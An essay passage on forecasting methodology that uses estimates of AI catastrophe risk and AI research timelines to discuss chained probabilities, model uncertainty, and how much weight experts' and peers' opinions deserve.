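Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. So they thought it twice as likely that companies would be able and eager to build such systems and would find safe ones much harder to make. Multiplying the last three gives 0.5% for them and 25% for him, so his figure is fifty times theirs. Writing out the premises shows that the disagreement is about whether people would catch and contain the failures. Someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that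 the superforecasters were less worried about everything.

The superforecasters' own answer for the total was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 50% and 10%, another gives 10% and 50%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 5%, 5% and 1%, so their median total is 5%. When combining a group's forecasts, it is therefore better to work out each person's total before taking the median.

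Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far superforecasters' skill extends to questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was also reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the sixth premise, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to replace humans in power is largely an ethical question. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

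The wording of a premise also matters. The same superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first premise an 80% chance, but gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance. AGI and the systems in that premise are defined differently, but Carlsmith left open whether the difference is large enough to explain the gap.

### How errors build up along a chain

Small errors in the probabilities of the premises become large errors in their product. If Carlsmith had put each of his first five premises ten percentage points higher, his total would have been 12%, and ten points lower would have made it 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence that one of these premises deserves 40% rather than 50%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but someone who is too pessimistic will tend to err the same way at every step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his totals ran from about 1% to about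 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

A long chain of premises may also make the total probability too low. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, and if they give only 90% to each of ten nearly certain steps, the product is 35%. Yudkowsky called this the "multiple stage fallacy". To check for it, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he admitted that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

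Premises can also depend on one another. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given* the first. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If they are hard to control, each of three failures has an 80% chance, and if they are easy, each has a 10% chance. Judged separately, each failure has a 45% chance, and multiplying the three chances together gives 9%. But once one failure has happened, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 72% and the chance of the third, after two failures, to 79%, which makes the correct probability of all three 26%.

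Carlsmith correctly asked for conditional probabilities, but he warned that people struggle to imagine that a premise is true and adjust their other beliefs to match. Dependence between premises can also lower the overall probability. For example, a trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make a larger disaster less likely.

The product also leaves out every route that doesn't fit the premises. For example, a company might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treated his product as a lower bound for this type of catastrophe and said he would add a percentage point or two for the other routes. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave the six premises a combined probability of 30% but put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

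Lifland also objected to how Carlsmith had divided up the problem. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe leads people to lower risk estimates than asking how it might reach a state where catastrophe has become very unlikely. This could happen because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of four things that must go right an 80% chance ends up with a 41% chance of safety, and so a 59% chance of disaster. If the same person gives each of four things that must go wrong a 50% chance, the chance of disaster is 6%. Forecasters can check whether their numbers are consistent by writing the argument both ways and comparing the answers, though this won't show which answer is right.

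### Modelling AI research

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI systems come to do more and more of the work of AI research. It starts from METR's measurements of the *time horizon*, the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It estimates how long the horizon must become before AI systems can replace a company's human programmers, and how much computation and research reaching that horizon will take.

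The authors try to account for three things that a forecaster would leave out by drawing a straight line through METR's measurements. Computing power and research staff may grow more slowly in future, AI systems already help with the research that improves them, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last. The inputs include the growth of computing power and staff, how much AI systems speed up programming, and their "research taste", meaning how well they choose experiments and learn from them. Some of the values come from data, but the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

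The simulation has three stages. The first leads up to an *Automated Coder*, an AI system that can do all of a company's programming. In the second, AI systems get better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste, until there is a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI systems improve themselves, and the main question is whether each doubling of their ability takes more or less time than the one before. The doublings get shorter if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's settings, this happens in 38% of the runs when better taste is the only thing driving progress.

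The model produces a probability distribution for the date of each milestone. Lifland and Kokotajlo, the two authors who published forecasts in December 2025, both adjusted it. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. His all-things-considered forecast was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median from his own settings and widened the range on both sides. His intuition was that the milestone was less than five years away, but he mostly went with the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

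### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind. He would expect human-level AI sooner if the revenue of AI companies grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Saying this in advance is easier for someone with an explicit model, because they can see which quantity a new fact is evidence about and how much the forecast depends on that quantity.

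By April 2026, the evidence pointed to faster progress. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. New measurements led them to shorten their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The new doubling times follow from measurements, but the shorter horizon requirement is a judgement that another forecaster might not share.

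In August, the AI Futures Project added a way to forecast the same milestone without relying on time horizons. It uses *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. In the simplest version, the time left is:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

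Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the milestone in spring 2028. But he regarded 1.04, a figure from a METR study, as roughly the lowest the present uplift could be. At that value, the quantity has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and delays the milestone until 2030.

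Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo chose five, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly. Anyone who treats Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts as separate evidence will therefore count some of Lifland's opinion twice.

The authors also forecast the milestone from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He moved the model's date only one month earlier, because of how events had compared with his group's earlier predictions. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated studies would be, because the methods share most of the same model and the same person chose the settings for each. The authors acknowledged that they might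 have unconsciously favoured settings that fitted what they already believed.

On 5 November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

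Such a large change from one report would be reasonable if the report settled the value of an important input, but METR's estimate was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had also removed the most important data from the published version, so outsiders largely had to trust METR's reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

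### Vivid scenarios

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research. Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, but each detail makes the whole scenario less likely to be true. Amos Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Professional forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave a higher probability than those asked only about the break, which could have happened for any reason. The break was easier to imagine when the forecasters were given a cause for it.

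In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through a specific possibility in detail is useful, even if it is unlikely. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, though the group still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. The most likely year can have a probability of only 15%, so a reader who remembers the title as a prediction will be more confident in 2027 than the group was. The group's published probability distributions avoid this problem, but they are harder to remember than the story.

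### When the model is wrong

A forecaster can choose every input carefully and still get a bad answer because the equations are wrong. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the date for a *superhuman coder*, a milestone somewhat beyond the Automated Coder, moved about five years later on the model's central settings. About one year of this came from new values for the inputs that govern time horizons, and another from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from fixing the model itself. The old version left out the computing power that experiments need and the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements. It also overestimated how much early AI systems speed up research, partly because of a programming error.

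The old model's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. Judging by the new version, he should have moved it further. Running the old model more times would not have helped, because every run contained the same mistakes.

A forecaster can allow for this with a weighted average:

P = *w* · P(model) + (1 − *w*) · P(otherwise)

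Here *w* is the probability that the model is sound, P(model) is the model's output, and P(otherwise) is the probability of the event if the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is sound. She uses the 12% from Laplace's rule for the case where it is wrong. Her forecast is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 53%.

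The formula matters most when a model gives an extreme answer. If a chain of premises gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe, but there is a one in ten chance that the chain is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 3%, then the total risk is about 0.3%. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong, so refining the premises would hardly change it.

Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August forecast, made this kind of adjustment. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He did not publish a value for *w*. A *w* of 0.8 would fit if the chances when the model is wrong are 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, but a *w* of 0.5 would also fit if those chances are 50% and 70%. Readers therefore can't tell from his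 adjusted forecast how much he trusted the model. A forecaster who wants others to be able to check an adjustment should state *w* and P(otherwise) separately.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasts like these have a more basic fault. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmarks suggest. He also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on those benchmarks implied. If he is right, models that rely on time horizons give dates that are too early. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less than OpenAI, while METR's November report covered only Anthropic, so the two findings may differ mainly because they describe different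 companies.

### Distrust of long arguments

Some forecasters think that long arguments about AI deserve little weight even when nobody can find the faulty step. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere wrote that estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy, partly because he distrusted chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. A word like "goal" can change meaning slightly from one step to the next, and a reader may accept every step without noticing that the conclusion no longer follows. Sempere also suspected that people had mainly found and passed on the arguments for high risk.

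Carlsmith had shared some of these doubts in his original report. His picture seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he had a sense that visions of this type usually turn out wrong. He also knew that most of the friends and colleagues he discussed it with had chosen to work on AI risk. But he replied to critics of long chains that a short argument may just leave its steps unstated, and that some events really do require many things to happen. Kokotajlo defended his group's timelines model more modestly, saying that he did not trust it very much but trusted no other single method more.

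Sempere's objection is a good reason to lower *w*, but the effect on the forecast depends on P(otherwise). If a chain gives a 5% risk and a forecaster would otherwise put the risk at 1%, lowering *w* from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces her estimate from 4.6% to 3%. But if she would otherwise put it at 20%, the same change raises her estimate from 6.5% to 12.5%. Distrusting the argument for an 80% risk lowers the estimate only because most people would otherwise put the risk below 80%.

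Cotra had the same difficulty with timelines. She said that general outside-view cautions are often hard to include in a final estimate because their implications aren't clear. "The future is hard to predict, so be very uncertain" suggests spreading the probability more widely, which raises the chance of AI that transforms the world in the next few years. "Predictions that something extraordinary will happen very soon have a bad record" suggests lowering that chance. She therefore spent most of her effort looking for specific claims in her model that might be wrong, since these usually show which way to move the estimate.

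A reader suggested combining the two cautions by widening the distribution and moving more of the added probability to later dates. Cotra said she did try to account for such things and often made her distributions wider than felt reasonable. But she expected to gain less from thinking about them further.

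## How much weight the opinions of others deserve

Forecasters who have built their own model still have to decide what to do when others disagree with it. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after the superforecasters put the risk at 1%, while Kokotajlo changed one of his inputs partly because two colleagues saw it differently. Lewis proposed a strict rule in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Under this rule, people forming an all-things-considered view should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one *epistemic peer*, meaning someone as well informed and as likely to be right as they are. They should give experts more weight than themselves or their peers.

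Almost everyone accepts a weak version of this. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday has a reason to reconsider after seeing all the neighbours' bins out on Tuesday. Lewis's rule is much stronger, because it still applies after a person has studied a question for months and found one side's arguments convincing.

### Two people and a tree

Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After telling each other all their reasons, Adam thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks the chance is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6. But Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers. If the shape of the leaves impresses Adam more than Beatrice, the mistake is as likely to be his as hers. The right answer doesn't depend on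 which person is judging, so they should both move to 0.6 as well.

Adam and Beatrice can improve their average score by splitting the difference between his 0.8 and her 0.4. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while 0.6 scores 0.36. Adam can't tell which of them is right about this tree, so over many such trees, sticking to his own number would do no better than tossing a coin to choose between the two. Whether or not the tree is an oak, splitting the difference scores 0.04 better than the coin toss does on average.

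Lewis adds that Oliver could make money from Adam and Beatrice if they refused to change their probabilities. He could pay Beatrice 45p for a ticket worth £1 if the tree is an oak, then sell it to Adam for 75p. Both would think they had a bargain, and Oliver would keep 30p whatever the tree was. This gives Adam and Beatrice a reason to agree, but only the symmetry between them is a reason to settle on the middle, since Oliver could not exploit them this way if they both gave oak a probability of 0.8 either.

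Lewis concedes in a footnote that averaging people's estimates can give the wrong answer, and uses an example from Hal Finney. Two coins land out of sight. One person learns that the first is heads, another learns that the second is heads, and each reports a 1/2 chance that both are heads. Once they hear each other's estimate, they should both be certain, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have said zero. Averaging would leave them at 1/2. People who hold different evidence need to combine it, and averaging works best when people have interpreted the same evidence differently.

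### Crowds and clocks

The gain grows with the number of peers. If *n* people make independent guesses that scatter around the truth with a typical error of σ, the typical error of their average is:

σ / √*n*

Suppose one person's guess at the number of sweets in a jar is typically off by 200. The average of ten guesses will typically be off by about 63, and the average of a hundred by 20. Someone who hears the other 99 guesses but sticks to their own will therefore typically be off by ten times as much as if they had used the average. These figures hold only if people make separate mistakes. If thick glass adds 50 to everyone's guess, averaging more guesses won't remove that error.

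Lewis compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can see the clock learns nothing more about the time by checking the sundial. This fits the standard formula for combining independent estimates, which weights each one by 1/error². If the sundial is typically off by ten minutes and the clock by one second, the clock should get 360,000 times the weight.

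But experts on the future are rarely that much more accurate. If a forecaster's dates for some technology are typically off by ten years, and an expert's by five, the forecaster should give the expert's date 80% of the weight and their own 20%. Lewis is right that most people should move a long way towards the experts, but his conclusion that their own view should count for almost nothing holds only where the gap in accuracy is very large.

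His practical rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. He warns especially against arguments that seem to settle a matter at once. For example, a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, even though all of them had taken the introductory course in which a student may learn that it must.

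In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky had earlier given a reason to ignore such polls. Facts give rise to arguments, and experts form their beliefs by hearing the arguments, so he concludes that someone who already knows the argument learns nothing more from the expert's belief. If Yudkowsky is right, Adam can disregard Beatrice's opinion, since he has heard all her reasons.

This works for a mathematical proof that one can check line by line. But Adam and Beatrice agree about which features of the tree matter and differ over how much each one counts. Lewis observes that most disagreements are like this. Beatrice's verdict gives Adam evidence about whether he has weighed the reasons correctly, which he can't get from the reasons themselves. The same is true of someone who has read every argument about whether people will be able to control advanced AI and still has to decide how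 strong each one is.

### "How are you better?"

People who disagree with experts often point out the experts' failings, but Lewis thinks they usually forget to ask whether they would do better themselves. Suppose a forecaster dismisses what machine-learning researchers think about AI risk because their salaries depend on building AI. The researchers still know far more than he does about how the systems work, so their bias removes only part of their advantage. He may also be biased, perhaps by his reputation for predicting disaster. Even if he isn't, a biased expert may be closer to the truth than an unbiased amateur. For example, drug companies want favourable trial results, but these are easier to get when the drug works. And even if he is a better judge than the researchers, well-informed people outside the industry may be better still, and he should be less confident if they don't share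 his confidence.

A forecaster might believe she has found something the experts have missed. Lewis suggests showing it to them. If they change their minds, she was right about its importance, and if they don't, she should give it less weight. He also describes Pablo Stafforini's idea for turning this into a bet. The forecaster and a sceptic hire an expert to read her argument, each predicts how the expert will react, and whoever is wrong pays the fee.

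### When experts have no reason to be right

Yudkowsky thinks people can often tell where experts will go wrong by looking at what the experts stand to gain from being right. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he contrasts the stock market with the Bank of Japan. Anyone who finds a mistake in a share price can make a fortune from it, and their trades correct the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted one should therefore distrust himself. But only the Bank of Japan could change Japan's money supply, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew, so they could go on making a mistake that outsiders could see.

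Yudkowsky concluded from reading economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could possibly know. Less than a month later, under new leadership, the Bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%.

The example is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound, since growth after a single policy change doesn't show what caused it. A reader also pointed out that between 1992 and 2007 Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, and that its unemployment rate never went above 5.6%. Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too, so Yudkowsky was taking one side in a dispute between economists, not standing alone against the experts.

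In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that successful dissent usually means picking the right side in an existing dispute. He compares this to picking the likely winner from four long-distance runners, which is far easier than winning the race. He expects a person to pick the right side many times, but to make a real advance on what the world knows no more than about twice in a lifetime. He doesn't think people can settle in general whether they are better than, for example, doctors. He once feared that his girlfriend's migraine was brain damage, but he also cured his dandruff with a shampoo that his dermatologist had never mentioned. He advises checking each time and keeping track of the results.

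Eliezer Yudkowsky once bet $25, at even odds, that physicists would never find the Higgs boson. Experiments had already ruled out 90% of the range where it could be, and he had read enough attacks on modern physics to doubt the theory. Physicists found it in the remaining 10%. He says this taught him to trust physicists more, but it also shows how easily someone who reads a field's critics can conclude that the whole field is broken. A reviewer of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* thought that people who claim to detect failing institutions should have decent evidence that they are above average.

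Lewis published his essay shortly before the whole book came out, but he had heard this argument and answered it. He accepts that some important questions have few experts. Public health researchers, for instance, know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine on its own. He thinks that even on such questions, a few specialists usually know more than a newcomer. He also thinks bad incentives weaken the link between what experts believe and what is true, but seldom reverse it.

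People who reject modesty often list mavericks who turned out to be right. Lewis replies that we must also count the mavericks who turned out to be wrong, and that there are more of them. The best contrarians he knew of were right more often than chance but less than half the time. Suppose unpopular theories in some field are right 5% of the time, and the ones a particular contrarian supports are right 30% of the time. Her support is then strong evidence for a theory and a good reason to investigate it, but anyone who has to bet, including her, should still bet against it.

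### Choosing whom to trust

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that nobody can defer without first using their own judgment. He once asked a defender of modesty why, if everyone's opinion counts equally, he didn't believe in God as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that anyone who may trust their own reasoning about God needs to explain why they can't trust it on other questions.

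Lewis gives God's existence a probability of about 10%. He largely discounts the billions of believers because they did not reach their belief independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, because believers are more likely to choose that subject. Intelligent and well-informed people are mostly atheists, but he sees too many impressive exceptions to go much lower than 10%.

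Each of these adjustments is Lewis's own judgment. He admits this, and says that choosing which experts to count can begin to look like an inside view. He compares starting beliefs to eyesight, which people needed to build the first instruments, though they now rely on the instruments for most of what they know. So both men accept that people must use their own judgment to choose their experts. They disagree about how often it helps to judge the question itself as well, and Lewis thinks it rarely does.

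Yudkowsky also tried to state the modest position as a rule that people must estimate their reliability from the broadest group they belong to and ignore whatever sets them apart. In his example, if a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies that everyone should think there is a one in three chance that they are asleep right now. That is absurd, but Lewis does not hold that people must follow this rule. He allows them to count real differences in knowledge and ability, and asks only that they apply the same standards to themselves as to everyone else.

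### What philosophers say about peers

Philosophers call Lewis's treatment of Adam and Beatrice the *equal weight view*, a name from Adam Elga's paper *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Thomas Kelly had defended the opposite, *steadfast* position in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose the leaves and bark support 0.4, as Beatrice judged, and Adam misread them. Under the equal weight view, Beatrice should move to 0.6, away from what the evidence supports, because of Adam's mistake. Kelly thought a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their belief. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but he still held that the original evidence counts too.

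This is hard to use as advice, because Adam also feels sure he has read the leaves correctly. If both of them follow the rule "stay put if you are right", neither will change his mind. Lewis suspects that steadfast philosophers are mostly claiming that people are entitled to keep a belief, not that keeping it will make them more accurate. Forecasters want to be accurate, so the equal weight view is more useful to them.

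Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, gives an example that makes the steadfast position harder to accept. Suppose people who are short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get only one calculation in six right. A man works out an answer and then learns that the room has too little oxygen. He should now think his answer has about a one in six chance of being right, even if he can find no mistake in it and has in fact made none. Evidence about a person's reliability can therefore matter even when their reasoning is sound.

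Christensen also writes that two philosophers picked at random are likely to differ on roughly half of the 100 questions in a large survey of the profession. A philosopher who feels sure of most of her answers must therefore believe that she is either very lucky or exceptionally talented. Something similar applies to anyone with confident views on many disputed questions about AI.

In his paper, Elga limits the scope of the equal weight view. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too. Each has already concluded that the other is often wrong about such questions, so neither regards the other as a peer, and the view doesn't require them to give both opinions equal weight. People therefore don't have to abandon every disputed belief, but they also have an easy way to dismiss opponents. Many people who disagree about AI risk are in this position,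 since they also disagree about how AI systems learn and how governments behave.

### Modesty about modesty

The equal weight view seems to defeat itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, as Lewis admits, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis replies that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, and that milder forms of modesty face the same problem. He settles for being modest about everything except modesty itself, a solution he calls inelegant.

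Elga had proposed a similar exemption. Christensen objects that philosophers reach their views about rational belief by the same fallible methods as their other views, so it is hard to see why this one should escape doubt. His alternative is to let people doubt the theory while continuing to follow it. He imagines a student who holds her beliefs cautiously because she knows she is fallible. More experienced students then persuade her that rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility, so she suspects that her cautious beliefs are irrational. But she has learned nothing to suggest that she makes fewer mistakes than she thought, so she has no reason to become more confident in those beliefs. By contrast, someone who learns that they were short of oxygen when they worked something out also has a reason to think their answer is wrong.

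If Christensen is right, modest people can accept that their theory may be false and keep applying it. The problem is less pressing for forecasters, because they can check whether averaging opinions makes their forecasts more accurate.

Ngo (2017), in *Epistemic modesty*, accepted the symmetry argument but found another difficulty. A person who allows for flaws in their reasoning becomes a little less confident, but the corrected reasoning may also be flawed and need correcting, and so on without end. If each correction removes a tenth of the distance between a belief and 50%, a belief at 90% falls to 86%, then to 82%, and reaches 55% after twenty corrections. The process is harmless if each correction is half as large as the last, since the belief then never drops below 82%. Ngo doubted that the corrections could stay small, because meeting one equally good reasoner who strongly disagrees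 can require moving to 50%. But that meeting provides new evidence, unlike worrying again about the same flaws.

### Who the experts on AI are

Lewis's rule depends on finding the right group of experts, and his essay gives an example of how hard that can be. Someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible might have asked explosives specialists, who would probably have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Choosing the right group required knowing that the question was really about physics.

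AI risk raises this problem with several groups. Machine-learning researchers know the most about today's systems but have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to an accident. People who study AI catastrophe full-time know the arguments best, but, like philosophers of religion, they tend to choose the subject because they already take it seriously. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on other subjects. People also defer to individual thinkers. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel questioned how far anyone should defer to Yudkowsky, given his record.

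Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if only an expert can recognise another expert. Outsiders can't test expertise in such a field directly, or indirectly through a linked field where they can test it. Bridge-building is not an island, because anyone can see whether a bridge stays up. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do next year isn't one either, because anyone can wait and check. Forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction looks much more like an island, unless skill at short-term forecasts is a good sign of skill at this long-term one.

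As a compromise for difficult cases, Lewis suggests deciding for oneself how to break a question into parts, then deferring to experts on each part. Astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but they were wrong about whether a rocket could provide it, a question outside astronomy. Someone using Carlsmith's premises could likewise ask engineers whether companies will be able to build the systems, and ask people who have studied industrial accidents whether anyone would contain the damage.

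If no group stands out on some part of a question, Lewis thinks nobody should be confident about that part. In *Trusting Experts*, a debate with Habryka about deference, Lewis said that effective altruists in particular should be more cautious about taking positions that go against expert opinion.

### Larsen's case against deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that superforecasters' views about AI risk deserve very little weight. He listed four good reasons for deferring to someone and explained why he thought none applied to superforecasters.

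| Reason to defer | When it applies | Why Larsen thinks superforecasters fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A good record | The record is in the very field in question | They have greatly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and skill at geopolitics doesn't carry over |
| Selection for being right | Others can check the answers, as in mathematics or engineering | The selection is much weaker, and their poor forecasts about AI outweigh it |
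| Correct arguments | The person regularly changes one's mind with arguments that hold up | Those he had met were sensible but knew little about AI, and relied on base rates |
| Much greater intelligence | The person is also honest | Becoming a superforecaster is no better a sign of it than a perfect score on a college entrance test |

Larsen acknowledged that he knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about AI's effects on the real world, such as company revenue, though he doubted they would have been good. The people he recognised near the top of a competition to forecast AI in 2025 were specialists in AI risk, but he noted that he was more likely to recognise specialists.

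A former employee of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had often asked skilled forecasters about AI risk and found that they neither knew the main arguments nor wanted to discuss them. This doesn't apply to the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, since they had his arguments in front of them. Another forecaster guessed that 30% to 60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they spent enough time practicing. He placed forecasting questions on a range from geopolitics, where generalists do well, to the best move in a chess game, where only chess players do, and wasn't sure where long-term questions about AI belong.

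### Which criticisms hold up

One commenter accepted that superforecasters' benchmark record should count against them, but thought Larsen's reasoning was partly circular. Larsen believes that AI is more like a new and more intelligent species than an ordinary technology. Superforecasters mostly disagree, and he treats this as a sign that they reason badly about AI. He agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs, but denied that this was circular. He said that one good reason to defer to people is that they make arguments he judges correct, and that superforecasters had not given him this reason. He added that there might be other reasons to defer to them, which he was not addressing.

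People have to start from their own judgment, as Lewis also concedes, but the circular reasoning does harm when disagreement is the only sign of incompetence. If rejecting the comparison with a new species shows that a forecaster can't reason about AI, then no forecaster's rejection of it could count as evidence. One way to avoid this is to judge forecasters by faults that a person with no opinion about AI risk would also recognise, such as failed predictions or ignorance of how companies train their systems. Larsen's point about the superforecasters' record passes this test, and his complaint that they know little about AI could pass if someone checked and confirmed it, but his rejection of their base rates does not.

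The commenter also asked someone to work out mathematically how much a poor benchmark record should matter. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. At first she thinks they are as likely as she is to be the better guide, so she weights the two estimates equally and arrives at 10.5%. She then learns how badly they did on benchmarks, and judges that such a poor record is three times as likely if they are the worse guide to the risk than if they are the better one. Her odds that they are the better guide fall from 1:1 to 1:3, so their estimate gets a quarter of the weight and hers rises to about 15%. The likelihood ratio would have to be around 50, rather than 3, for their view to make almost no difference.

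Even a ratio of 3 may be too high. The superforecasters' total for Carlsmith's premises was low because they expected people to contain the failures, not because they doubted that companies could build dangerous systems. Someone can underestimate next year's AI test scores and still be a good judge of how governments and companies respond to accidents, although faster progress would leave less time to respond. Larsen's evidence is therefore a better reason to discount superforecasters' timelines than to discount their risk estimates.

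Larsen's supporters could answer that nobody else has a proven record on these questions either, so each person may as well rely on their own view. The commenter thought this a common mistake, and the formula for combining estimates shows why. The forecaster whose dates are typically off by ten years gives 80% of the weight to an expert whose dates are typically off by five. If their errors are independent, the combined forecast is typically off by 4.5 years. If she then learns that the expert's dates are also off by ten years, she should raise the weight on her own view from 20% to 50%, but the combined forecast will now be off by about seven years. Her own dates are no more reliable than before, so she should give a wider range than she did when she trusted the expert.

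## Counting the same evidence twice, and how to correct for it

A forecaster who combines her own predicted date with an expert's improves her forecast only if the two of them can make different mistakes. If she took her date from the expert's last report, averaging the two dates would gain her nothing, whatever weights she chose.

Bayes' rule guards against this as long as the likelihood ratio of each distinct piece of evidence goes in only once:

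odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Each likelihood ratio a forecaster multiplies in has to account for the evidence she has already counted. For a second opinion, she should ask how much more likely she was to hear it if the claim is true than if it is false, *given* that she had already heard the first.

People who argue about AI risk know they often break this rule. In 2023 a writer on LessWrong complained that people who base their views on others' opinions rarely check whether those opinions were formed independently. The writer thought that repeating an opinion because of its author's status is harmful, since the next listener will count it again. People can also count evidence twice in other ways, some of which affect even those who watch for repetition.

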